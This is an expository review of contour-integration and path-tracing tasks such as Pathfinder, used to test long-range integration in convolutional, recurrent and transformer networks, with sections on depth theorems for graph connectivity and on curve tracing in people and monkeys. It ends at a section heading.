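# Contour-integration and path-tracing tasks as probes of long-range integration in neural networks

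## What contour and path tasks ask of a network

Contour-integration and path-tracing tasks are vision tests that use artificial images of dashes, lines or small striped patches on a plain background. To answer correctly, an observer must combine information from regions too far apart for one local filter to cover. This is called long-range integration. Psychologists devised such tasks to study how people group scattered edges into whole objects. Machine-learning researchers adopted them to find out which neural networks can combine distant evidence, where in the network they do it, and how many steps it takes.

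Classifying photographs is a poor test of long-range integration because a network can often name an animal from a patch of fur. In *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*, Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025) trained networks whose convolutional units covered no more than 33 by 33 pixels. Even the worst of them classified photographs only about ten percentage points less accurately than a standard network. High accuracy at object recognition therefore does not show whether a network can combine information from distant parts of an image.

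A typical path-tracing image is a black square, 150 pixels wide, containing many short white dashes. Some dashes line up end to end, with small gaps between them, to form two long winding paths, and the rest form shorter paths around them. The task is to determine whether two white circles mark both ends of one long path or one end of each. *Learning long-range spatial dependencies with horizontal gated recurrent units* (Linsley, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduced this task as Pathfinder.

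A window 20 pixels wide, moved across the picture, does not reveal the answer at any single position. Near a circle, it shows the circle and the next dash or two, which look the same whichever answer is right. In the middle of a path, it shows aligned dashes with no hint of what lies at either end. Counting does not help either. If the circles share a path, one long path has two marked ends and the other has two bare ends; if they do not, each long path has one marked end and one bare end. Either way, the image contains two marked ends and two bare ends, so a tally of everything seen through the window would be the same. The answer depends on the chain of links from one circle towards the other, and a single wrong link can reverse it.

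Researchers use two families of such tasks. In detection tasks, the network must decide whether a contour is present. The usual display is a field of Gabor elements, small striped patches that each have one orientation. In half of the images, some of the patches line up along a curve. People see this curve stand out because of good continuation, the Gestalt principle that elements on a smooth curve seem to belong together. In connection tasks, every image contains contours, and the network must decide what a given point is connected to. Pathfinder is one example. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used another to test vision-language models, systems that take in an image and answer in text. The model was given a picture of wires and had to list, in order, the coloured dots along one of them.

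A network can often solve a detection task from partial evidence. A run of six aligned elements in one corner is unlikely to arise by chance, so the network may answer correctly without linking the whole contour or knowing which contour it has found. Neither shortcut works in a connection task. A network that detected every path in a Pathfinder image perfectly would still have to guess the answer, because every image contains two long paths. Success at detection is therefore weak evidence that a network can trace. Chance accuracy also differs, from 50% on a yes-or-no question to almost zero when the answer is an ordered list of five dots.

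### How information crosses an image inside a network

A vision network consists of layers of units, and each unit holds a number computed from other units. A convolutional layer applies a small grid of weights, say 3 by 3, at every position in the image, multiplying each pixel under the grid by the matching weight and adding up the products. A grid with positive weights on the left and negative weights on the right gives a large sum at a vertical edge and roughly zero on plain background. The next layer does the same to the resulting map of sums, so its units can respond to combinations of edges.

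A unit's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect its activity. With 3-by-3 filters, it is 3 pixels wide after one convolutional layer and 5 after two, so to connect points a hundred pixels apart, a network needs many layers, larger filters, or a step that shrinks the map along the way. In AlexNet, an early convolutional network, units in the fifth layer have receptive fields 195 pixels wide. Receptive fields that wide make integration possible, but the network still has to compute the right answer from the pixels in them. Linsley and colleagues point out that the number of shapes a path can take grows exponentially with its length. Learning a separate template for every shape therefore soon becomes infeasible.

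Everything so far describes a feedforward network, which computes each layer once, from earlier layers only. A recurrent network updates the same units repeatedly over several timesteps, and two kinds of connection make this useful for contours. Horizontal connections link units in the same layer that represent different image positions. A unit that responds to one dash can use them to raise the activity of the unit at the next dash, which then does the same for its neighbour. Researchers call this step-by-step labelling of connected elements incremental grouping. Top-down connections run from later layers back to earlier ones, so the network can use a rough guess about a whole object to correct local detail. The brain's visual areas contain both kinds of connection, and much of this research aims to learn what each contributes.

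Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) observe in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* that a recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps can be rewritten as a feedforward one by stacking one copy of the recurrent layer for each timestep. Results in favour of recurrence are therefore almost always about how many weights and training images a network needs, and whether it can run for longer when a path is longer, rather than about what feedforward networks can compute in principle.

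A vision transformer can pass information between opposite corners of an image in its first layer. It cuts the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a list of numbers. In every layer, each patch computes a weight for every other patch and takes in a mixture of their contents according to those weights. This operation is called self-attention, and a layer has several attention heads side by side, each with its own set of weights. Following a path may still take several layers, because which patch matters next depends on where the path has led so far, and one round of attention does not supply that information.

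### What a failure or a success can mean

A network may fail one of these tasks because its architecture cannot integrate over long distances or because of how it was trained. The clearest case of a training problem comes from *Never Train from Scratch* (Amos, Berant and Gupta, 2023). In earlier work, a transformer that started from random weights and received Pathfinder images as sequences of 1,024 pixels had scored 71.4%. On Path-X, the same kind of task with 16,384 pixels, it had stayed at chance. Amos and colleagues kept the model configuration and the task images, but first trained the model to predict missing pixels in those images before it saw any answers. Accuracy rose to about 88% on both tasks. Researchers had for years cited such failures as a reason to design new architectures, but a large part of the problem was how they had trained the transformer.

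Smaller differences in set-up can also affect whether a network solves the task. Among the residual networks (deep convolutional networks with links that skip layers) that Linsley and colleagues tried, only the 152-layer one solved Pathfinder. A year later, in *Disentangling neural mechanisms for perceptual grouping*, Kim, Linsley and colleagues (2019) found that the 50-layer version solved it too. They trained on 60,000 images instead of a million, but went through them many more times and tried four learning rates.

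A network can also appear unable to do a task because it had too little training data. Funke and colleagues trained a 50-layer network on problems about whether shapes in an image were the same or different and on problems about spatial arrangement. With 1,000 training images it did worse on the same-different problems, but with 28,000 it reached high accuracy on both kinds. Low resolution could also be a cause, especially in vision-language models, where neighbouring lines might fall into the same patch and blur together. It is unlikely to be the main cause for Hong and colleagues' spiral images, because no patch contained more than one coloured dot and doubling the resolution did not substantially improve performance.

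Success is also hard to interpret, because a network may have found a shortcut, a cue that gives the right answer without the integration the task is meant to require. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) suggest that shortcut learning may be common to all learning systems, including biological ones. Funke and colleagues found that a contour task they had designed themselves was open to shortcuts.

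Their images showed a main outline of three to nine straight segments, either closed or open, among distractor lines of one or two segments. People told closed from open about 88% of the time, and a 50-layer network reached 99.95%. The researchers then trained a second network, BagNet-33, whose units can respond only to patches of 33 by 33 pixels. It came close to 90%, so the first network's high accuracy was not proof of contour integration. Maps of the evidence BagNet-33 used showed that an open outline often had a short segment with a free end, small enough to fit into one patch, while the distractor lines' segments were all too long to look like that. The designers had missed this local solution even though they had taken care to put a main outline of the same kind into both classes.

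The larger network apparently made little or no use of BagNet-33's trick. When the researchers added distractors with short segments, BagNet-33 failed and the larger network did well. Yet the larger network fell almost to chance when the lines changed in width or colour, whereas people scored about 90% with white lines in place of black. It remains unclear what the larger network had learned instead.

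### Controls

Task designers try to make shortcuts useless. Their basic method is the matched negative, an image that has the opposite answer but otherwise differs as little as possible. For each display with a contour, Doshi and colleagues made a second image with the same background and element positions, but randomized the orientations of only the elements that had formed the contour. A network therefore can't use density or position to tell whether a contour is present.

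The second long path in Pathfinder serves a similar purpose, because with only one, a lone circle or a loose end could reveal the answer. Linsley and colleagues also start the two long paths close together. Otherwise the circles would tend to lie farther apart in the "no" images, and a network could answer by measuring the distance between them. The short distractor paths bring every image to the same total number of dashes.

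Varying the path length also helps show how a network solves the task. A network that relies on memorised shapes should get worse quickly as paths grow, because the number of possible shapes multiplies, while a network that links one dash to the next needs only more links. Researchers therefore train the same architecture on easy and hard versions and measure how fast its accuracy falls, which Kim and colleagues call straining. A stricter test is to train a network on short paths and then test it on longer ones. Passing suggests that the network has learned a procedure and not just the statistics of its training set, but it is not proof. The larger network in the closed-outline study coped well with outlines of more segments than it had met in training, yet it failed when line width and colour changed.

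Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World*, reversed the usual logic by changing only the distant evidence. They hid one segment of a contour from a network that had learned to fill in hidden parts of photographs, held the two segments beside the gap fixed, and rotated five segments farther away by up to 90 degrees. The network's filling changed, and was often fainter or more diffuse when the distant segments were out of line. Nothing near the gap had moved, so the distant segments must have caused the change. The researchers show this on example images and report no average over many, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

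### Locating the integration

Suppose the controls hold and the network does integrate. Four kinds of evidence help to determine where and how.

If the minimum number of timesteps a recurrent network needs increases with path length, information probably spreads along the path at a limited speed. Linsley and colleagues found that their recurrent network needed 4 steps for paths of 6 dashes, 6 steps for 9 dashes and 8 steps for 14. They tried only 4, 6 and 8 steps, so these figures are coarse, and the shortest paths may need fewer than 4.

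Another is the accuracy of probes at each layer. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the activity of one layer, usually leaving the network unchanged. If it can tell contour from no contour at layer five but not at layer two, the information has become easy to read somewhere in between. The network need not use that information, though, and because the probe is trained on the correct answers, it may do part of the computation itself. Much depends on what the probe is trained to recover. Hong and colleagues trained one probe to recover the colour of the dot at the current position and another to recover the colour of the next dot along the line, which separates information about the current position from information about where the path continues.

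Ablation (called a lesion in some papers) means disabling part of a network to see what it contributes. Researchers can do this before or after training, and the two experiments test different things. Kim and colleagues removed horizontal or top-down connections before training, which tests whether a network can learn the task without them. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) replaced the output of five attention heads in trained vision transformers with an average value, which tests what those particular networks rely on. A trained network may depend on a part even though another network could learn the task without it.

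The last kind of evidence is the pattern of a model's errors. A model that follows a line and loses it should slip onto a competing path, a nearby curve to which a tracer can wrongly switch, whereas a model that guesses should make mistakes of every sort. In the wiring task of Hong and colleagues, where the wires never crossed, jumps to a neighbouring wire made up 40 to 54% of all errors, depending on the model. Error patterns cannot show which layer lost the path, but analysing them requires only the model's answers. For commercial models whose internal activity outsiders cannot inspect, they are often the only one of the four kinds of evidence available.

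## How many processing steps a path needs

Path tracing can be treated as a graph problem, where a graph is a set of nodes with edges joining some pairs of them. In a Pathfinder image, each dash is a node, and an edge joins two dashes when one continues smoothly into the other. The circles mark two nodes, and the task is to decide whether a chain of edges connects them. Computer scientists call this problem graph connectivity and have studied since the 1960s how many steps it takes. They mostly assume the edges are already known. A vision network starts from pixels and must also work out which dashes join, so it needs more computation overall.

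### Passing a label along, or doubling the reach

In a chain of 16 dashes with a circle at each end, 15 edges separate the circles. With incremental grouping, a label that starts at the first dash spreads one dash per step and reaches the last dash after 15 steps. If labels start from both circles at once, they cover dashes 1 to 8 and 9 to 16 after 7 steps and meet in step 8. In both cases, the number of steps grows in proportion to the length of the path. It also depends on how far one connection reaches. If each dash could pass its label three dashes ahead, a label starting at one end would reach the other in 5 steps.

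A different scheme doubles its reach in every round. Each dash keeps a list of dashes that it connects to, which at first holds only itself and its neighbours. In each round, it adds the lists of all the dashes on its own list. The reach grows from 1 edge to 2, 4, 8 and 16, so four rounds cover the 15 edges. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, write the rule as follows, where B_r(i, j) means that a path of at most 2^r edges leads from i to j:

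B_(r+1)(i, j) is true if, for some node k, both B_r(i, k) and B_r(k, j) are true.

Doubling needs more memory and longer-range connections than label passing. Label passing needs only one mark per dash and connections between neighbours. Doubling needs a record for every pair of dashes, or 256 records for 16 dashes, and it must combine records from dashes that may lie anywhere in the image. Self-attention, unlike convolution, has the connections to do this.

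A layer of self-attention can even triple the reach, as Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) show in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*. Suppose each node has a list of all the nodes within r edges of it. The layer compares these lists and finds an overlap between any two nodes up to 2r edges apart. Each node then adds the lists of the nodes whose lists overlap its own, which extend another r edges. After L layers, the reach is 3^L edges.

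| Dashes in the chain | Label from one end | Labels from both ends | Doubling | Tripling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 64 | 63 | 32 | 6 | 4 |
| 1,024 | 1,023 | 512 | 10 | 7 |

### How far a stack of convolutions reaches

In a convolutional network, the distance that matters is in pixels. If the filters are k pixels wide and move one pixel at a time, each layer widens the receptive field by k − 1 pixels. After L layers, its width is

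1 + L(k − 1).

With 3-by-3 filters, a unit needs 75 layers before its receptive field spans a Pathfinder image 150 pixels wide. Real networks need fewer layers because they use striding, which skips positions when computing a layer. With a stride of two, for example, the network computes the layer only at every second position, and each later layer then widens the receptive field by twice as many pixels as before.

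The formula gives the whole region that can affect a unit, but most of that region has very little effect. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) measures a pixel's influence by how much the unit's activity changes when the pixel changes slightly. Influence travels along routes through the layers, and a central pixel has many more routes to the unit than a pixel at the edge. In a one-dimensional network with two layers of width 3, the five pixels in the receptive field have 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 routes. With ten layers, the outermost pixel still has one route, while the central pixel has 8,953.

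As layers accumulate, this profile approaches a bell curve. If all weights are equal, its standard deviation is √(L(k² − 1)/12), which grows only with the square root of the number of layers. For the 75-layer network above, the standard deviation is about 7 pixels, so roughly 95% of the influence along each axis comes from within 14 pixels of the centre, although the receptive field is 151 pixels wide. In simulations of networks with up to dozens of layers, Luo and colleagues found that the effective size grew as the number of layers to the power 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5.

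Equal weights are a simplification, and the derivation for random weights describes a network before training. Luo and colleagues found that the effective receptive field grows during training and striding enlarges it considerably. A distant circle can therefore still influence the unit, but a small effective receptive field suggests that this influence is weak when training starts. This may be one reason why deep convolutional networks can be slow to learn long paths.

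### What the theorems rule out

The oldest result concerns the perceptron, an early network with one layer of detectors. Each detector outputs 1 or 0 depending on a limited set of pixels, and the perceptron outputs "yes" if a weighted sum of the detectors exceeds a threshold. In *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, Minsky and Papert (1967) defined the order of a property as the smallest k for which a perceptron can compute it using detectors that each depend on at most k pixels. Convexity has order at most 3 for images of any size, because a perceptron can test it by checking, for every pair of points in the figure, that the midpoint is also in the figure. Connectedness has no finite order. At least one detector must cover a number of pixels that grows at least in proportion to the square root of the image's pixel count, which is the width of a square image.

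Their argument for detectors of limited width is short, and it works for a tracing task as well. Imagine two wires that run from left to right. At each of two places, far apart, they either swap positions or run straight on. Does the wire that starts on top also end on top? It does if the wires swap at neither place or at both, and it does not if they swap at only one. Write f for the perceptron's weighted sum. No detector covers both places, so a swap at the second place changes f by the same amount whatever happens at the first:

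f(both) − f(first only) = f(second only) − f(neither).

It follows that f(both) + f(neither) = f(first only) + f(second only). A correct perceptron would need both terms on the left, and neither on the right, to exceed the threshold, which is impossible. This is a precise version of the problem with tallying what a small window shows in a Pathfinder image.

Minsky and Papert concluded that connectivity has an "inherently serial character". They contrasted the perceptron with a step-by-step procedure that scans the image and traces the boundaries it meets. The procedure only has to store two positions at a time, which takes about 29 bits for an image of 150 by 150 pixels. For networks with a second layer of detectors, they conjectured, without proof, that the number of detectors would approach the number of closed curves one can draw in the image.

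The known limits for transformers are conditional. Merrill and Sabharwal build on earlier proofs that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. This class contains the problems solvable by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size whose gates turn on when enough of their inputs are on. Most complexity theorists believe that graph connectivity lies outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no single fixed-depth transformer can solve connectivity for graphs of every size. Widening the transformer as the graph grows would not change this unless the width grew faster than any polynomial.

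A small amount of extra depth overcomes this limit. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, proved that the number of layers need only grow with the logarithm of D, the largest distance between two connected nodes. They also showed that using far fewer layers would require a much wider network, provided that a well-known conjecture about parallel computers holds. The conjecture is that computers that each have limited memory need a number of communication rounds proportional to log N to tell one ring of N nodes from two rings of N/2. Every node has exactly two neighbours in both cases, so local evidence can't distinguish them, much as in Pathfinder.

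Sanford and colleagues also compare transformers with graph neural networks, in which nodes exchange messages only with their neighbours. Unless these networks are very wide, their depth must grow as a power of the graph's size. The theorem does not cover convolutional networks, but they also pass information only between nearby positions, so they would probably have a similar disadvantage on long paths.

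Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer that uses 17 layers to set up the problem, two for each doubling and one to read out the answer, for a total of 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers for n nodes. Thirty-two layers are enough for 128 nodes, and 80 are enough for about 2.1 billion. However, the construction needs n³ blank tokens as working space, about two million for 128 nodes, and it receives a complete table of the edges as input. It proves that a solution exists but would not be practical to run on images.

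### Why a fixed network can still solve fixed images

These theorems don't rule out a feedforward network solving Pathfinder, because they concern graphs that grow without limit, while a Pathfinder image has a fixed size and a few dozen dashes. In *On Connectedness*, Wang (2000) makes the same point about perceptrons, reading Minsky and Papert's theorem as a statement about scaling. For any one image size, a perceptron with a separate detector for every connected figure would work, but as images grow it would soon need too many detectors.

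Wang offers a recurrent alternative, a grid of 30 by 30 oscillating units in which each unit excites its four neighbours and one global unit inhibits them all. Units on the same connected figure synchronize, while separate figures move out of phase with each other. Within two cycles of oscillation, the network correctly treated a drawing of a cup as one figure and the written word "cup" as three. Wang designed the connections by hand, so the result shows that local recurrence can compute connectedness, but not whether training would find such a solution.

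The theory is more informative about paths longer than those in training. A network with a fixed number of layers has a fixed maximum reach, and if it solves the task by linking elements, its accuracy should drop sharply beyond that distance. Ye and colleagues saw such a drop in simplified transformers trained on random graphs. The two-layer model was at least 99% accurate for nodes up to 9 edges apart, the three-layer model for nodes up to 27 apart, and neither was reliable beyond its limit. These limits match the predicted reach of 3^L for a model with L layers. A standard two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9.

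A recurrent network can instead run for more steps, provided that its learned update still works when repeated more times than in training, which the theorems do not guarantee.

### What a network can express and what training finds

Training sometimes finds suitable weights, though a proof that they exist does not guarantee this. Sanford and colleagues trained small transformers on a pointer-following task with sequences of 100 letters. The model had to find the most recent earlier occurrence of the current letter, move to the letter after it, and repeat this hop k times. Four layers were enough for up to 4 hops, five for 8 and six for 16. The trained models' attention patterns also resembled the doubling scheme in the proof.

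Merrill and Sabharwal found a similar relation in transformers that had to track a long series of rearrangements of five objects, a task that resembles following five wires through many crossings. Doubling the length of the series required about 4.8 more layers. With depth fixed at six layers, the length the models could handle grew only logarithmically with their width.

Ye and colleagues report a training failure in a standard two-layer transformer. After training on random graphs of 20 nodes, it got almost every new graph of the same kind entirely right. On graphs made of two separate ten-node chains, the share it got entirely right fell to nearly zero, even though the longest distance in a chain is 9 edges, which two layers can handle. Adding layers did not fix this.

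The model had learned to count edges as a shortcut, which often works because two nodes that each have many edges in a random graph are probably connected. Ye and colleagues traced the shortcut to training graphs in which connected nodes were too far apart for the model to link. Training on those graphs strengthened the counting because it often gave the right answer where linking could not. When the researchers removed those graphs from the training set, the same two-layer transformer solved the separate chains. Their mathematical account covers only a simplified transformer under restrictive assumptions, but the experiment with the standard model supports it.

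Ye and colleagues got the best results from training sets that included distances up to the model's limit but none beyond it. A one-layer model can in principle link nodes 3 edges apart, but when they trained it only on graphs with distances up to 2, it did not generalize to distance 3.

Nobody in these studies trained a network on images, and the counting shortcut would not work in Pathfinder, because a dash in the middle of a path has two neighbours whichever answer is right. A network too shallow to span the paths would more likely stay near chance, unless the images contained some other cue. But chance accuracy can also come from poor training, as it did for the transformer that Amos and colleagues raised above chance on Path-X by changing how it was trained.

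## How people and monkeys trace curves

People can spot a smooth contour among scattered elements in less than a fifth of a second, but they need more time to follow longer curves. Detection seems to need only links between neighbouring elements, which the visual system can form across the whole image at once, while tracing seems to require passing a label along one curve.

### Linking neighbouring elements

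Field, Hayes and Hess (1993), in *Contour integration by the human visual system*, ran five experiments with fields of Gabor elements, some of them aligned along a jagged path. Hess, May and Dumoulin (2013) explain that observers could not use local density to find the path.

Observers found the path even when the gaps between elements were considerably larger than the elements. They also found it reliably when elements along the path differed in orientation by up to 60 degrees. Detection was significantly worse when the elements were slightly misaligned or turned to lie side by side across the path.

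A single long filter could detect a straight path, because it would respond strongly to any row of elements under it, but a path that turns sharply at each element soon leaves the strip the filter covers. Field and colleagues therefore proposed that filters at neighbouring positions exchange information when their preferred orientations fit together, a pattern of links they called an association field. The association field of a horizontal element links it to elements on its left and right that continue it along a smooth curve, but only weakly or not at all to a parallel element directly above.

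In *Model Cortical Association Fields Account for the Time Course*, Gintautas, Ham and colleagues (2011) examined whether such links could work fast enough to explain human detection. They showed people two images side by side, one containing a wiggly, nearly closed outline made of short fragments and the other containing only randomly rotated fragments. After 20 to 200 milliseconds, a masking image interrupted processing. Accuracy rose quickly with viewing time, with time constants of 30 to 91 milliseconds depending on the outline's complexity.

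The researchers compared these results with a model of V1, the primary visual cortex, which is the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. The model has an edge detector for each position and orientation. If a_t(i) is the activity of detector i after t rounds, the update is

a_(t+1)(i) = f( a_t(i) × Σ_j K(i, j) a_t(j) ).

K(i, j) measures how much more often edges i and j occur together in images with an outline than in images without one, and f keeps activity between 0 and 1. With repeated multiplication, edges with well-aligned neighbours stay active, while the activity of isolated edges declines. The model can't add new edges, because a detector with zero activity stays at zero.

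After a few rounds, the model adds up all remaining activity and uses the total to decide whether an outline is present. The model reproduced the effect of complexity on human accuracy and some of the time course. It did not explain why people need longer for complex outlines. Gintautas and colleagues suggest that this may involve areas beyond V1. The total would also be useless for a connection task like Pathfinder.

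Researchers disagree about where the association field is. Reuther and colleagues, in work on masking, crowding and grouping, place it in areas V2 to V4, which follow V1. Another view is that later feedforward stages do more of the grouping because their larger receptive fields cover several elements at once. Doshi and colleagues compared a purely feedforward network that works this way with people on contours of varying curvature.

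### Response time and distance along the curve

In 1986, Jolicoeur, Ullman and Mackay asked people whether two marked points lay on the same curve. Response time rose in proportion to the length of curve that people had to trace. This suggests that people follow the curve instead of comparing the two positions directly, since two points can be close together in the image but far apart along a winding curve. People can follow the curve without moving their eyes.

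Jeurissen, Self and Roelfsema (2016), in *Serial grouping of 2D-image regions with object-based attention in humans*, describe the increase in time with length as linear, which is what label passing at a constant speed would produce. Under a doubling scheme, going from 10 to 20 units of length would add as much time as going from 20 to 40.

A linear increase is consistent with two accounts of attention, which Crundall, Dewhurst and Underwood describe in *Does attention move or spread during mental curve tracing?* Researchers first thought that a small window of attention, like a zoom lens, moved along the curve and left the traced part behind. Later evidence suggested that attention spreads, so that it still covers the start of the curve when it reaches the end. The whole curve ends up marked as one object only if attention spreads.

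*Incremental grouping of image elements in vision* (Roelfsema and Houtkamp, 2011) combines fast detection and slow tracing in one theory. In base grouping, neurons tuned to particular combinations of features, such as two edges in line, can all respond in parallel as soon as the image arrives. But the brain cannot have a neuron for every long curve, so it has to link distant elements through incremental grouping, in which attention spreads along the chain between them.

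### The spread of activity in monkey visual cortex

Recordings from monkeys show what this spread may look like in the brain. The monkey looks at a fixation point, and two curves appear: a target curve, which is connected to that point, and a distractor, which is not. The monkey must then move its eyes to the dot on the target curve. Experimenters record from V1 neurons with small receptive fields and compare their responses when the receptive field lies on the target curve and when it lies on the distractor.

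In *How the visual brain can learn to parse images*, Mollard, Bohte and Roelfsema (2026) summarise results showing that the initial burst of activity after the image appears is not enhanced on the target curve. After a delay, neurons responding to the target curve fire more than those responding to the distractor, and this enhancement arrives later at places farther along the curve. Other researchers have also found enhanced responses to a traced curve in human visual cortex. The delays are good evidence for incremental grouping, because there is no obvious reason why a single feedforward pass would mark the near end of a curve before the far end. But recordings alone can't show whether the animal's decision depends on the enhancement in V1 or the enhancement is a by-product.

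V1 activity also changes over time for reasons that may be unrelated to tracing. In *A probabilistic model of visual segmentation explains early visual cortical dynamics*, Biswas and Coen-Cagli (2026) model V1 as part of a system that divides an image into segments. The system starts from a random division, then alternates between estimating what each segment looks like and estimating which pixels belong to it. A model neuron's average firing corresponds to the current estimate of an image feature, and the variability of its firing corresponds to the remaining uncertainty.

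In simulations with 12 natural images, the model's firing peaked early and then fell, and its variability declined over the iterations, as both do in V1. The researchers left out the first four iterations, in which the random start caused an overpowering burst. Firing was also somewhat higher where the model's assignment of a pixel to a segment was less certain, often near a border.

Biswas and Coen-Cagli's model shows that a late change in V1 activity is weak evidence of tracing on its own. Stronger evidence is a difference in activity between target and distractor that appears later at points farther from the start of the curve. The model does not replace the account of curve tracing, because it has no cued starting point from which a delay could grow. Biswas and Coen-Cagli cite the gradual spread of attention as an earlier finding and do not try to derive it.

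### Why tracing speeds up when curves are far apart

Tracing slows down near a distractor and on sharply curved stretches. In 2014, Pooresmaeili and Roelfsema tested in monkeys how distance from the distractor affects tracing, using a target curve that came close to the distractor at one place. When they narrowed this gap, the enhancement arrived later at points beyond it but not at points before it, so the delay must arise at the gap itself.

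The growth-cone account explains curve tracing as a spread of enhanced activity through several visual areas at once. Neurons in higher areas have larger receptive fields and connections that span larger distances in the image, so activity can cover more of the curve per step. But a large receptive field is useful only while it contains the target curve alone, because enhanced activity could otherwise spread to the distractor curve. Tracing therefore advances fastest in the area with the largest receptive fields that exclude the distractor.

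If a curve is 54 pixels long and each step covers one receptive field, tracing it with receptive fields 9 pixels wide takes 6 steps. If a distractor comes so close along 9 of those pixels that only 1-pixel receptive fields fit, that narrow stretch takes 9 steps and the other 45 pixels take 5, for a total of 14. The label then reaches every point beyond the narrow stretch 8 steps late, with no delay at the points before it.

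More generally, if speed is proportional to the local distance w(s) between the curves at position s, tracing time is proportional to

∫ ds / w(s).

Enlarging the whole image multiplies ds and w(s) by the same factor, so the time is unchanged. This fits an older finding by Jolicoeur and Ingleton that response times hardly change when people view the display from closer up, even though the curve then covers more of the visual field.

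Jeurissen and colleagues extended the account to two-dimensional objects. Their participants judged whether two dots lay on the same object. The response times best fit a model in which activity spreads from one dot to fill the object, using receptive fields small enough to stay inside its boundaries. In this model, activity fills wide regions faster than narrow ones.

The evidence that tracing uses several areas is indirect. Response times and V1 latencies show when a label arrives, but not which area carried it. A V1 circuit with both short and long horizontal connections might produce similar delays, provided something prevented the long ones from acting near a distractor.

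### A network that learns to trace by trial and error

Domijan and Marić had earlier built a network that implemented the growth-cone account for curves, but they set its connections by hand. Mollard and colleagues asked whether a network could learn to trace from rewards, as monkeys do. Their network receives an image with a red pixel on one curve and must choose the blue pixel on the same curve as the target of an eye movement.

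The network has two pathways. The feedforward pathway selects the scale at which activity spreads. At each of four scales, with filters 1, 3, 9 and 27 pixels wide, a small two-layer network classifies whether activity can spread safely through a patch. A patch of a curve image is safe if all the line pixels in it are connected and lie in a straight line. If the distractor enters a 9-pixel patch, or the target bends inside it, the unit for that patch should stay inactive, and activity then has to pass through smaller units.

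The recurrent pathway spreads the label. Each of its units can receive input from its four nearest neighbours at the same scale and from overlapping units at the next scale up. These signals do not excite the unit directly. They switch off an inhibition that otherwise keeps it silent, an arrangement that Mollard and colleagues modelled on two types of inhibitory cell in the mouse visual cortex, VIP and SOM cells. In simplified form, the rules for one unit are

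V = min(1, N), S = max(0, 1 − V), Y = g × max(0, F − S).

N is the input from neighbours and from the larger scale, and F is the input from the layer below. V, S and Y are the activities of the VIP cell, the SOM cell and the unit itself. The gate g is close to 1 if the feedforward pathway marks the patch as safe, and 0 if it does not.

A unit on the target curve with F = 0.8 and an open gate is silent at first, because N is 0 and S is therefore 1. When the label reaches a neighbour and N rises to 1 or more, S drops to 0 and Y becomes 0.8. Additional active neighbours cannot raise Y further, because V stops at 1. The label also doesn't have to weaken from one unit to the next, because each unit's level depends on its own input. In an earlier network by the same group, units excited each other directly, and the label faded along long curves. To start the process, the new network learned to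 strengthen the input from red pixels enough to overcome the inhibition without input from a neighbour.

Learning in the recurrent pathway uses a rule called RELEARNN. The network first runs until its activity stops changing, or for at most 30 timesteps. An output unit for each pixel then gives the reward the network expects for looking there. The network usually picks the pixel with the highest value and sometimes tries another. It receives a reward r of 1 for a correct choice and 0 otherwise, and computes the error

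δ = r − Q,

where Q is the expected reward for the chosen pixel. If Q was 0.6, δ is 0.4 after a correct choice and −0.6 after a wrong one. A separate feedback signal from the chosen output measures how much each unit influenced the choice. Each connection changes according to δ, this signal and the activity of the two units it joins. All of this information could be available at a synapse in the brain, which is the main reason why the researchers call the rule biologically plausible.

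### Longer curves, objects and human response times

Mollard and colleagues trained five networks, starting with curves of 3 pixels and adding a pixel whenever accuracy reached 85%, up to 7 pixels. The networks needed 23,200 trials on average and ended at 100% accuracy. The researchers then tested them on fifteen curves of 30 pixels, and the networks made no errors. Guessing between two blue pixels would succeed on all fifteen about once in 33,000 attempts, so the test rules out guessing, but fifteen curves are too few to rule out an error rate of several per cent.

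The networks also reproduced the gap's effect on monkeys, although they had not been trained on such images. A narrow gap delayed the label only at points beyond it, because the label had to pass through units with small receptive fields at the gap. The networks had learned to spread activity along the curve, and the feedforward pathway determined how far it could spread at each step.

The networks needed more help to move from curves to two-dimensional objects. The researchers started with the recurrent weights from curve tracing but replaced the feedforward pathway with one they had trained to recognise patches without a boundary. They then continued the reward training, and all five networks passed 85% accuracy within 100 trials, while accuracy on curves remained at 100%. The procedure for spreading a label therefore transferred almost intact, but the networks needed a new criterion for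 where it could spread.

To compare the networks with people, the researchers counted the timesteps until the label reached the blue pixel and measured how much of the variance in human response times this count explained. The noise ceiling in the table is an estimate of the most variance any model could explain, given the noise in the human data.

| Images | Combinations of image and dot position | Network with four scales | Growth-cone model | Noise ceiling |
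|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled shapes | 60 | 55% | 63% | 67% |
| Objects in photographs | 510 | 15% | 16% | 24% |

On scrambled shapes, the network explained about four fifths of the variance that any model could explain, and versions with two or three scales did significantly worse. The growth-cone model may have done better because it can use any number of scales. On photographs, the network explained somewhat less than two thirds of the explainable variance. It had an advantage over people there because the researchers gave it filled-in object shapes instead of the photographs. It explained more than an earlier recurrent model that estimated response times from its own uncertainty, which explained 21% on the shapes and 7% on the photographs.

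The network learned only part of what it does from rewards. Mollard and colleagues first trained the feedforward pathway with correct answers for every patch, using 50,000 images for curves and 10,000 for objects, and then froze it. The network therefore had the rule that connected, straight pieces belong together before it earned its first reward. The researchers also used the same weights at every position in the image, which they acknowledge is biologically implausible. In their earlier single-scale network, learning without shared weights took about seven times as many trials. That network could learn both pathways together from rewards, but when the researchers tried this with four scales, grouping did not consistently emerge at all of them.

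## One recurrent layer against deep convolutional networks on Pathfinder

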